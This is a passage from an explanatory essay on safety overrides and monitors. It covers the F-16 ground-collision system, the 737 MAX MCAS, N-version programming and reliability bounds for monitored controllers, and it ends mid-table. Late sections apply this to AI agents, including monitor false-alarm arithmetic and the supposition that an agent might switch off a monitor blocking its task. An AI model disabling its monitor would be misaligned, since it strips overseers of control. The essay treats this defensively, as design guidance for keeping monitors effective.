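This is useful at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet. Its operators cannot check every program, and the researchers want their experiments to run as written. A filter prevents collisions by slightly changing the robots' course, so an experiment can continue after a near miss.

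An override could also mix the two commands in changing proportions, following, for example, 80 percent of the fallback's command and 20 percent of the controller's near the limit. Jäger and colleagues note that the two can cancel out. If the controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the mixture may drive the machine straight into it.

The filter needs more computing than a switch because it solves an optimisation problem on every cycle. When the command affects the motion linearly, this problem is a "quadratic programme", which computers solve reliably. For other machines the problem can be much harder, and Jäger and colleagues point out that it is then difficult to guarantee an answer before the cycle ends. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty with two methods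 whose number of steps has a fixed upper limit. For a machine with *n* actuators, the work grows no faster than *n* log *n* in one method and *n*² in the other. The running time also depends on the processor and the compiled program, so the limit on steps does not by itself guarantee an answer in time.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that safety filters are also difficult to develop by hand, especially the advanced optimising kind, and the project's team built a software framework for developing them. Safety conditions can also conflict so that no command satisfies them all, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a conventional fallback behind the filter.

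Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate the flicking back and forth that switches can cause, but Jäger and colleagues list rapid oscillation as one of the filters' main problems, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can turn the safety condition on and off repeatedly. Both may be right, since the mathematical solution varies smoothly but a real filter works from noisy measurements at fixed intervals. A switch is probably better for a machine with a slow processor or a fallback that people need to recognise. F-16 pilots accepted the automatic pull-up partly because it resembled what they had learned to do.

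### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

Classic Simplex requires a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. For some machines nobody knows how to write one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking each of the fallback's plans before relying on it. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines that computers control.)

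The controller proposes a command. A separate planner then adds further commands that should bring the machine to safety. For the car, the full plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake hard until it stops, and stay there. The gate simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the gate stores it and carries out its first command, which is the controller's. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the gate discards it and carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

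This works even if the planner is faulty, because the gate always holds a plan it has already checked. The rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first step, and the gate replaces it only with another plan that passes the check. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove that, if the check is correct and the machine starts with a safe plan, the machine stays within its limits whatever the controller and planner produce.

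This proof would also hold for a gate that rejected every new plan and so never let the controller do its job. The paper therefore also proves that the controller's command takes effect at every step if three conditions hold: the controller never issues a command that makes recovery impossible, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan.

Tests of the design simulated robots and aircraft crossing a circle from all sides. With 12 robots, the gate fell back on a stored plan ten times, and every robot reached its target. The closest two robots came within 1.724 units of each other, and the required minimum was 1.7. The aircraft were F-16s, and their planner used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft met without the gate, two passed within 175 feet of each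 other, although the standard threshold for a near collision is 500 feet. When the gate checked each plan against a stricter limit of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

The gate also interfered less than the original collision-avoidance system. In a case with four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the original kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the gate let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and so stay closer to their intended routes.

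Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, acknowledge that this approach needs a more complex gate, which has to check plans quickly. Their laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Checking one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. Faster code or more processors could make the checks fast enough. A late check is safe because the gate uses its stored plan, but if checks were often late, the gate would rarely use the controller's commands.

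With this design, engineers no longer need to verify the fallback, but they do need to verify the check and the simulation behind it. Traditional methods also need an accurate model, as Mehmood and colleagues point out, but a traditional fallback keeps measuring the machine and correcting its course. A stored plan in this design is a fixed list of commands, so small errors build up as it runs. The gate can allow for these errors by simulating the whole range of states the machine might reach, which took only about two milliseconds in the robot tests.

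### When the decision is wrong

Every gate described here relies on a model of the machine, and Jäger and colleagues measured what happens when that model is too simple. They made their delivery robot's controller steer the wrong way and relied on the gate to keep the robot within a metre of its path. The gate predicted one cycle ahead, or 0.05 seconds. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safe set, the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs, with a largest deviation of 0.982 metres. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, it strayed by up to 3.3 metres. On the real robot, the largest deviations were between 5.4 and 11.4 metres, depending on the fallback and the curve.

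The proof was valid for the equations, but the real robot did not follow them. Jäger and colleagues therefore made the gate predict further ahead, so that it acts sooner. When it predicted 0.5 seconds ahead, each of the two fallbacks alone kept the real robot within its limit, but a combination of the two did not. At 0.75 seconds, every version stayed within 0.69 metres. They found these values by experiment, so the margin may not hold on another surface or with a heavier load. For future work, they suggest adding effects such as wheel slip and slow actuators to the model used for the proof.

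Engineers can also allow for uncertainty in advance by requiring the fallback to work for every disturbance within a stated range. For the car, this means using the wet-road figure of 5 m/s² even when the road is dry. The limit at 50 metres then falls from 28.3 to 22.4 metres per second, so the gate will override unnecessarily more often. Engineers must take further steps to handle uncertainty about the current state, as opposed to how the machine will respond.

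Late detection lengthens the stopping distance, just as weak brakes do. The rover that Nesti and colleagues built gets a new distance reading every 0.1 seconds, and at its top speed of about 3 metres per second it travels about 30 centimetres between readings. The gate lowers the speed limit in steps as an obstacle gets nearer, and in tests this left enough room to stop in front of a wall. The team chose smaller distances towards the sides because the corridor was only about two metres wide and the rover would otherwise have kept stopping. They considered this acceptable because the neural network's output was limited to 1 metre per second, but this made the monitor depend on a property of the controller. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's output, the speed limits still held and the rover finished the course, though the test does not show that the side distances are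 safe at any speed.

For the balancing rod, the same team skipped the prediction step because time and computing power were short, so the monitor checked only the current state. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires prediction. Without it, they relied on the estimated safe set being much smaller than the real one. The rod never became unrecoverable in their experiments.

Sometimes an override has no safe fallback. The F-16's ground-collision system does not start its manoeuvre if the aircraft is flying too slowly, and it notifies the pilot. Two limits can also require different manoeuvres, as when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most urgent danger first, so it may avoid the ground by flying into the zone. A single system for both limits could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but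 it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Outside the safe set, an override can at most reduce the damage. The car that was 50 metres from the wall at 35 metres per second will hit it whatever the gate does, but full braking removes about 65 percent of the crash's energy.

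## Making an override that stays out of the way

An override that always acts in time protects no one if the people it interrupts switch it off. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a well-documented attempt to prevent this. The controller is the pilot, and the override is the automatic pull-up that rescued the unconscious student over Arizona in 2016.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

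*Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article by Shapiro, gives three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. First, the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not get in the pilot's way during low flight, ground attacks, dogfights or close formation flying. Third, it must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

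The order matters when the requirements conflict. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a briefing by the project's manager at NASA, states that the system may move the aircraft only if there is "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". In doubtful cases the system does nothing, so its designers accept some missed hazards. If preventing collisions came first, the system would pull up whenever it was in doubt, even in the middle of an attack run.

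According to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 already had six warning systems, which often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Annoyance only partly explains this, since a warning can't help a pilot who has passed out.

Ranking crash prevention last among an override's requirements can prevent more crashes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an override that intervenes readily would stop every crash, but pilots find it so irritating that they switch it off on a third of flights. It then prevents about 67 percent of crashes. An override that intervenes less readily would stop 98 percent, but pilots leave it on for 99 percent of flights, so it prevents about 97 percent. The real gap could be larger, because pilots have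 the most reason to switch off the first system on low-level flights, where they are most likely to need it.

### A budget of 1.5 seconds

To keep the system from interfering, the designers had to define "too early". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the recovery had been. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) that the anxiety rating showed whether a pilot had accidentally pulled up sooner or later than intended.

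The researchers measured each recovery by the time available, which is the number of seconds the pilot could still have waited and just cleared the ground with the best possible recovery. Zero is the edge of the safe set. The researchers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from the pilots' choices. If an automatic pull-up starts with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the designers do not count it as a nuisance. Air Force Magazine reports that the system activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

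Time is a better measure than height because jets dive at very different rates. The student's jet over Arizona was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would have lost at least 1,350 feet during a delay of 1.5 seconds. A jet sinking at 100 feet a second loses 150 feet in the same time. A fixed minimum height that protected the first jet would constantly interrupt the pilot of the second.

Lyons and colleagues call this interval the "nuisance budget", and errors in the system use it up. Skoog planned flight tests to measure how much the navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot each contributed to the total error. If that total exceeded 1.5 seconds, no setting would work, because the system would have to either pull up before the pilot wanted it to or risk hitting the ground.

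The fallback also has to be forceful. The test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed accepted a recovery only if it was timely and aggressive, meaning it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle pull-up would have to start sooner. Continuous filters adjust commands early and slightly, which fits poorly with aggressive recovery, but researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) keeps "do no harm" and freedom from nuisance as its criteria for a complete system.

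Even 1.5 seconds does not suit every flight, so pilots can choose between two settings. The "norm" setting has adequate safety buffers for most flying. The "min" setting has smaller buffers, which give less protection but allow very low flight without nuisance.

There is good but narrow evidence that this restraint earned pilots' trust. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in an earlier study expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false pull-up. But the Lyons interviews were qualitative, the test pilots had seen far more of the system than an ordinary squadron pilot would, and Skoog, who ran the project, co-wrote the Lyons study.

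### One manoeuvre, and when not to start it

The F-16's Auto GCAS has only one fallback, the wings-level pull-up. Engineers could verify that maneuver in advance, and the computer doesn't have to search for a better one in the last half-second.

The drawback is inflexibility. A pull-up could carry the jet into another aircraft, so a related system for avoiding mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres. Burns told Air Force Magazine that a heavily loaded transport aircraft might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it.

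The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it by hand or switch the whole system off. Two arrows on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot, move together as the danger grows, so an automatic pull-up need not come as a surprise. The pilot can also pull harder than the computer does. The first pilot the system saved did so, reaching seven times the force of gravity instead of five, and by Air Force Magazine's account recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic manoeuvre would have managed. (The magazine gives two different heights for what seems to be the same recovery, so the figure is rough.)

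Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page says the Arizona student regained consciousness during the system's pull-up and added to it. His instructor told Shapiro that at first he could not tell whether the student or the system had saved the jet. They worked it out afterwards from the cockpit recording.

Auto GCAS is restrained about taking control, but it is much less isolated from the rest of the jet. It has no sensors of its own and relies on the jet's navigation equipment, a stored map and the flight-control computer. These keep working if the pilot passes out, which is the most important failure to cover. Hobbs and colleagues point out, however, that if a navigation fault made the system misjudge which way up the jet was, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

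Automatic self-checks are meant to prevent this. For systems of this type, Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for unreasonable readings and for a missing "heartbeat", a signal that each working part sends regularly. Auto GCAS does not start its manoeuvre if a supporting part has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the wing already meets the air at too steep an angle. These exclusions prevent harmful or annoying pull-ups, but a pilot who passes out in any of these situations gets no help.

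### Counting the rescues

Lockheed Martin's undated page gives the highest count for the F-16, with 12 rescues since late 2014 that saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

The F-22, a stealth fighter, has a simpler version of the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits it with three rescues and Lockheed Martin with only one. In one of the disputed cases, an alarm sounded and the pilot, who had been disoriented, recovered without the automatic manoeuvre. Calling that a rescue means judging what he would have done without the alarm, which takes much more guesswork than the Arizona case.

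These totals also don't measure false alarms. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, which is strong evidence that the system acts when it should. Deliberate dives at a mountain can't show how often it acts when it shouldn't, and Skoog's programme had separate tests for that. False alarms matter even more in service. With 12 rescues across more than 600 F-16s, most pilots will never need the system, so if it made false pull-ups, most pilots would only ever see it act when it shouldn't.

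Demand for such systems is growing. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy was about to start fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler carrier jets. In December, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, Israel's defence ministry signed a contract to fit its F-16s with a system that takes control even if the pilot is unconscious.

### Flight 903 and the screens that went blank

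On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators, reports that the crew believed the autothrottle was holding their speed at 210 knots, but it had disengaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and stalled, rolled steeply left and right, and fell more than 3,000 feet.

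During the upset the main flight displays disappeared for two or three seconds, leaving a white diagonal line across each screen. The first officer said they vanished "when the situation was at its gravest". The computers that drew the displays contained a monitor for bad data. If the measured roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second, the software treated the reading as suspect, reset the computer and ran a self-test. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the software had rejected a correct reading.

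Losing them mattered because the crew could not count on seeing the horizon. According to the NTSB's *Loss of control during descent, Airbus A300B4-605R, May 12, 1997* (1997), the weather required them to fly by instruments, and for those seconds they had only the small standby ones. They recovered the aircraft, but one passenger was seriously injured and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

The NTSB found that the accident's probable cause was the crew letting the speed decay into a stall and then using poor recovery technique. It listed their misuse of the autothrottle as a contributing factor. The blank screens did not cause the accident, but the monitor made it harder to complete a recovery that was already under way. Airbus told the investigators that nobody had previously reported such a reset during an upset.

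The check resembles the "reasonable range" checks that protect Auto GCAS, but its fallback is different. When Auto GCAS finds a fault in itself, the pilot loses a protection but goes on flying as before. The A300's display computers responded to a possible fault by blanking the instruments the pilots were using. That is tolerable in level flight, where a pilot has time to look elsewhere. But the limit of 40 degrees per second made the screens most likely to go blank when the aircraft was rotating fast and the pilots had no time to do so.

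The monitor's false alarms were therefore concentrated in emergencies. It would have had an excellent record over years of ordinary flights, because airliners rarely roll so fast. The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset during an upset, and wanted airlines to warn their crews in the meantime.

An indicator on the same flight was too unobtrusive. When the autothrottle disengaged, three green bars went out and an amber label appeared. The NTSB observed that such steady signals do not draw attention, and that several other airliners used flashing text or a sound that continued until the pilot responded.

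Better thresholds alone are not enough, as a separate icing accident shows. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reports that both pilots' attitude displays blacked out during violent rolls, well before the aircraft reached the displays' specified limits. The standard production test did not check the equipment up to those limits.

### The 737 MAX and repeated intervention

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. Like an override, MCAS acted near a limit and moved the controls without a command from the pilot, but it was not a separate safety monitor. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes it as an aid that is good to have but that the aircraft does not need to fly.

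On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people aboard died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a page from Australia's transport investigator, the ATSB. The official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine contributing factors. One, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. That sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down in response.

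The pilots could stop each push only temporarily. According to the US regulator, the FAA (2022), when a pilot countered MCAS with the electric trim switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the cycle could continue for as long as the false reading lasted. The FAA's review of the aircraft lists the single sensor as the first safety issue and these repeated commands as the second.

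The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that this assumption, coupled with the repeated activations, was incorrect. The crew took longer and had little chance to prepare. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes a statement by the head of the Indonesian committee that the flight manual and the crew's training left out MCAS. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the Lion Air crash. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX return service* puts the deaths in the two accidents at 346.

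| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS before the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Predicted path meets the terrain map | High reading from one angle-of-attack sensor |
| If the data are bad | Self-checks are meant to block the manoeuvre | Acted on the false reading |
| Duration | Ends once the aircraft will clear the ground | Could repeat five seconds after each reset |
| What pilots knew | Training and a display that shows the danger growing | Not in the flight manual or crew training |

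Boeing's redesign limits when MCAS can act. MCAS now compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ too much, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and tells the crew, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2020). MCAS can also act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

Requiring the two sensors to agree makes MCAS unavailable more often. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000. The old design, which used one sensor, risked acting on bad data on one flight in 1,000. The new design switches MCAS off on about two flights in 1,000, but it wrongly pushes the nose down only if both sensors give similar false readings. This trade is sensible because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

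At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station, either of two protection systems can stop the reactor on its own. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that such an arrangement makes a failure to act less likely but may cause more unwanted activations.

### Why rare hazards produce mostly false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold without improving the quality of its information catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms, and raising the threshold does the reverse. Which error is worse depends on the consequences. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with the sensor that stops lift doors from closing on someone. False alarms matter less in the lift, because a delayed passenger can nearly always take the stairs.

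The rarity of the hazard matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Each day it produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 112 is real, although the monitor is right about 99.9 percent of all actions. The table shows what happens if the company improves the monitor in different ways.

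| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 5 | 1 | 83% |

Catching more of the harmful actions barely changes what the person reading the alarms sees. Only a much lower false-alarm rate changes it substantially. The monitor in the last row, which is similar in approach to Auto GCAS, is nearly always right when it acts but misses half of the harmful actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the missed actions can do and what else might stop them.

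If the monitor is passive, someone has to read the alarms. At five minutes each, 1,009 alarms a day take 84 hours to read, which is more than ten people's full-time work. Those people will find nothing wrong more than 99 times in 100, and may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly, as F-16 pilots did.

An override works without anyone reading its output, but it blocks about 111 harmless actions for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 111 times as much damage as an unnecessary block. Making a payment wait an hour for approval may do almost no damage. But if a block leaves a database half-updated, the override itself does harm. Auto GCAS's first requirement addresses this possibility.

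The calculation also assumes constant error rates. The rates changed on Flight 903, and a false-alarm rate from routine work may be a poor predictor of how a company's monitor will behave during an unusual incident.

Engineers can misjudge the value of a monitor if they don't know the base rate. Shapiro reports that Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but that the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of its accident data. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the analysis in 2003, he found that it counted accidents without the hours flown. After adding those hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. The system entered service in 2014.

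### What an off switch costs

An off switch protects people from a monitor that is wrong. It also makes them more willing to accept the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn Auto GCAS off was important to pilots' trust.

The drawback is that someone must decide to switch the system off before knowing whether the flight will go wrong. A pilot who switches it off for a low-level exercise and then passes out cannot switch it back on. The "min" setting reduces this risk by giving the pilot a reason to leave some protection running.

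Interrupting a single manoeuvre is safer in this respect, because only a conscious pilot can do it and the protection is still there for the next dive. On the 737 MAX, however, the trim switch stopped MCAS for only five seconds, and the crew needed to stop it for good. Other cockpit switches cut the power to the trim motor, but a crew that had never heard of MCAS had to work out that they needed them. A machine may need one control that interrupts the automatic system and another that stops it for good, and its operators have to know which to use.

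Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them might fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. The arrows on the display could encourage this, since they show how close the jet is to an automatic pull-up. The system is designed on the assumption that pilots will fly exactly as they did without it. If they do not, riskier flying offsets some of the protection, and a pilot who depends on the system is worse off when a self-check disables it.

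An F-16 pilot can be trusted with the override switch because pilots who fly into the ground have usually passed out or become disoriented, and don't want to defeat the system. An AI agent might disable a monitor simply because the monitor was blocking its task. With an agent, the switch therefore has to be out of reach of its commands and controlled by a person who can see why the monitor acted.

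## The chance that controller and monitor fail together

Even a monitor that is left switched on has to work when the controller fails. Suppose tests show that a controller mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000, and that its monitor, tested separately, also misses one in 1,000. A monitor is usually more likely to fail when its controller has failed, so both will usually fail in more than one dangerous situation in a million, the figure given by multiplying the two rates. Multiplying is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller has failed than at any other time.

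### Hard situations

A controller and its monitor can fail together more often than their separate failure rates would suggest, even if they share no wiring or code, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose neither part ever fails in 99 percent of dangerous situations. The other 1 percent are hard, perhaps because a reading sits exactly on a limit, and each part fails in one in ten of these. Each part then fails in one in 1,000 dangerous situations overall. Multiplying those two rates gives a joint failure in one situation in a million. But both parts fail in 1 percent × 10 percent × 10 percent of situations, which is one in 10,000, or a hundred times more often.

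Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1985. Its central quantity is the difficulty function *θ*(*x*), which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* defines as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails in situation *x*. In the example, *θ* is 0 for easy situations and 0.1 for hard ones. Littlewood and Miller later gave each part its own difficulty function, because teams that work differently may find different things hard. The probability that both parts fail is then

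*P*(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two separate failure probabilities. The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both parts. In the example it is 0.000099, while the product is only 0.000001.

If two teams work in the same way, they have the same difficulty function, and the covariance cannot be negative. It is zero only if every situation is equally hard. If the teams use different methods, situations that are hard for one part may be easy for the other, which could make the covariance negative and the pair more reliable than if the parts failed independently. Engineers hope for this when they build a monitor on a different principle from the controller. However, Littlewood and Rushby point out that the covariance is typically unknown and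 hard to estimate, so engineers can use the formula to explain joint failures but rarely to predict them for a particular machine.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from the same specification without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and checked 15 conditions to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Most of the conditions were geometric, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

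Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They estimated that the million inputs were equivalent to about 20 years of operation.

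Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so the overlap did not come from students picking up habits from the same lecturer. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed 936 times in all, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

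Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

### What the critics said

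The result embarrassed supporters of N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of a program and the versions vote. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped propose the method, and three of his former students criticized the experiment in a series of papers. They said that the students who wrote its programs had worked casually, that the 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small. In its own study of six programs, written to a much longer specification, Avizienis's group had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting the programs.

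Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The test has to compare when the programs fail, and the UCLA group had not published that analysis. They also argued that the longer specification prescribed which algorithms to use, which left the programs less room to differ. More persuasively, they cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, that also rejected independence and had one of the critics on its team.

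Knight and Leveson were right that the programs did not fail independently, but their data also show that diversity improved reliability. A single program failed on about 0.0007 of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 0.00004, roughly 17 times fewer. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on only about 0.000001 of inputs. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

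Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and got similar results. They gave the agents the 1986 specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Three-way voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*,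 also found that voting among AI-written programs achieved less than half the gain expected if failures were independent.

Keeping teams apart can also make errors in the requirements harder to catch. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because that would have restricted conversation between software and system engineers. Those conversations are an important way of catching requirements errors, which would have reached every version.

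### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect system

In the early 1990s, the engineers who assessed the Sizewell B nuclear station needed to estimate the chance that its two protection systems would fail together. Either system could shut the reactor down. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, much of it for extra functions such as testing its own hardware. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler.

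Littlewood and colleagues report that the software system was originally meant to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The regulator settled for one in 1,000 after an analysis showed that the risk would still be tolerable. Engineers can support these figures by testing. To be 99 percent confident of one in 1,000, they need about 4,600 realistic tests in a row without a failure, and for one in 10,000 they need about 46,000. By the same arithmetic, a claim of one in a million for the two systems together would take about 4.6 million tests. The experiments had ruled out the much easier method of multiplying the two failure probabilities.

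Littlewood and Rushby, one of whom had worked on the Sizewell assessment, instead multiplied the probability that the complex system fails, *p*<sub>A</sub>, by the probability that the simple system is imperfect, *p*<sub>B</sub>. A system is "imperfect" if its design would make it fail on at least one demand. They left out random hardware breakdowns, which are better understood and easy to add. Their argument has four steps.

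1. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails on this demand and the simple system is imperfect. If the complex system works, it shuts the reactor down. If the simple system is perfect, it does so instead.
2. An imperfect simple system might still cope with this particular demand. Assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex system does. The probability of joint failure is then at most the probability that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect.
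3. That probability equals *p*<sub>B</sub> times the probability that the complex system fails, given that the simple one is imperfect.
4. Suppose *p*<sub>A</sub> is already known. Learning that the simple system has a flaw somewhere says nothing about whether the complex system will fail on this demand, so the second factor in step 3 is just *p*<sub>A</sub>.

Therefore

*P*(both fail) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

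The fourth step would not work if *p*<sub>B</sub> were the probability that the simple system fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain the difference with two urns. One holds every demand the reactor might make, and the other holds every version of the simple system that its developers might have produced. A draw from the first urn determines whether the complex system fails, and a draw from the second determines whether the simple system is perfect. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply. But whether the simple system fails also depends on the demand, and the two failures are not independent because both systems face the same demand and a hard one is hard for both.

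This argument requires a much stricter standard. A system is imperfect whether it would fail on one demand in a billion or on half of them. If engineers know of a single flaw in the simple system, however rare its effects, *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the formula shows no reduction in risk from adding that system.

### The bound for a monitored controller

Sizewell's two systems both wait for an emergency, but a controller works all the time. For a controller and its monitor, Littlewood and Rushby therefore use failures per hour instead of failures per demand. They also add a term for equipment that the two share, such as a sensor:

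rate of missed hazards ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*.

*M* is the rate of dangerous failures that come from shared mechanisms. *F* is the rate at which the controller fails dangerously for all other reasons, and *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it could miss a hazard.

Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, so *F* is 0.001, and the probability that the monitor is imperfect, *P*, is also 0.001. If the controller and monitor share nothing, the bound is one missed hazard in a million hours. Now suppose 1 percent of the controller's failures come from a shared sensor. *M* is then 0.00001 and *F* drops to 0.00099, so the bound is 0.00001099, about 11 times as high. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect lowers this bound by only about 8 percent, to about 0.0000101.

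| Share of the controller's failures that come from shared mechanisms | Bound with *P* = 0.001 | Bound with *P* = 0.0001 | Bound with a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
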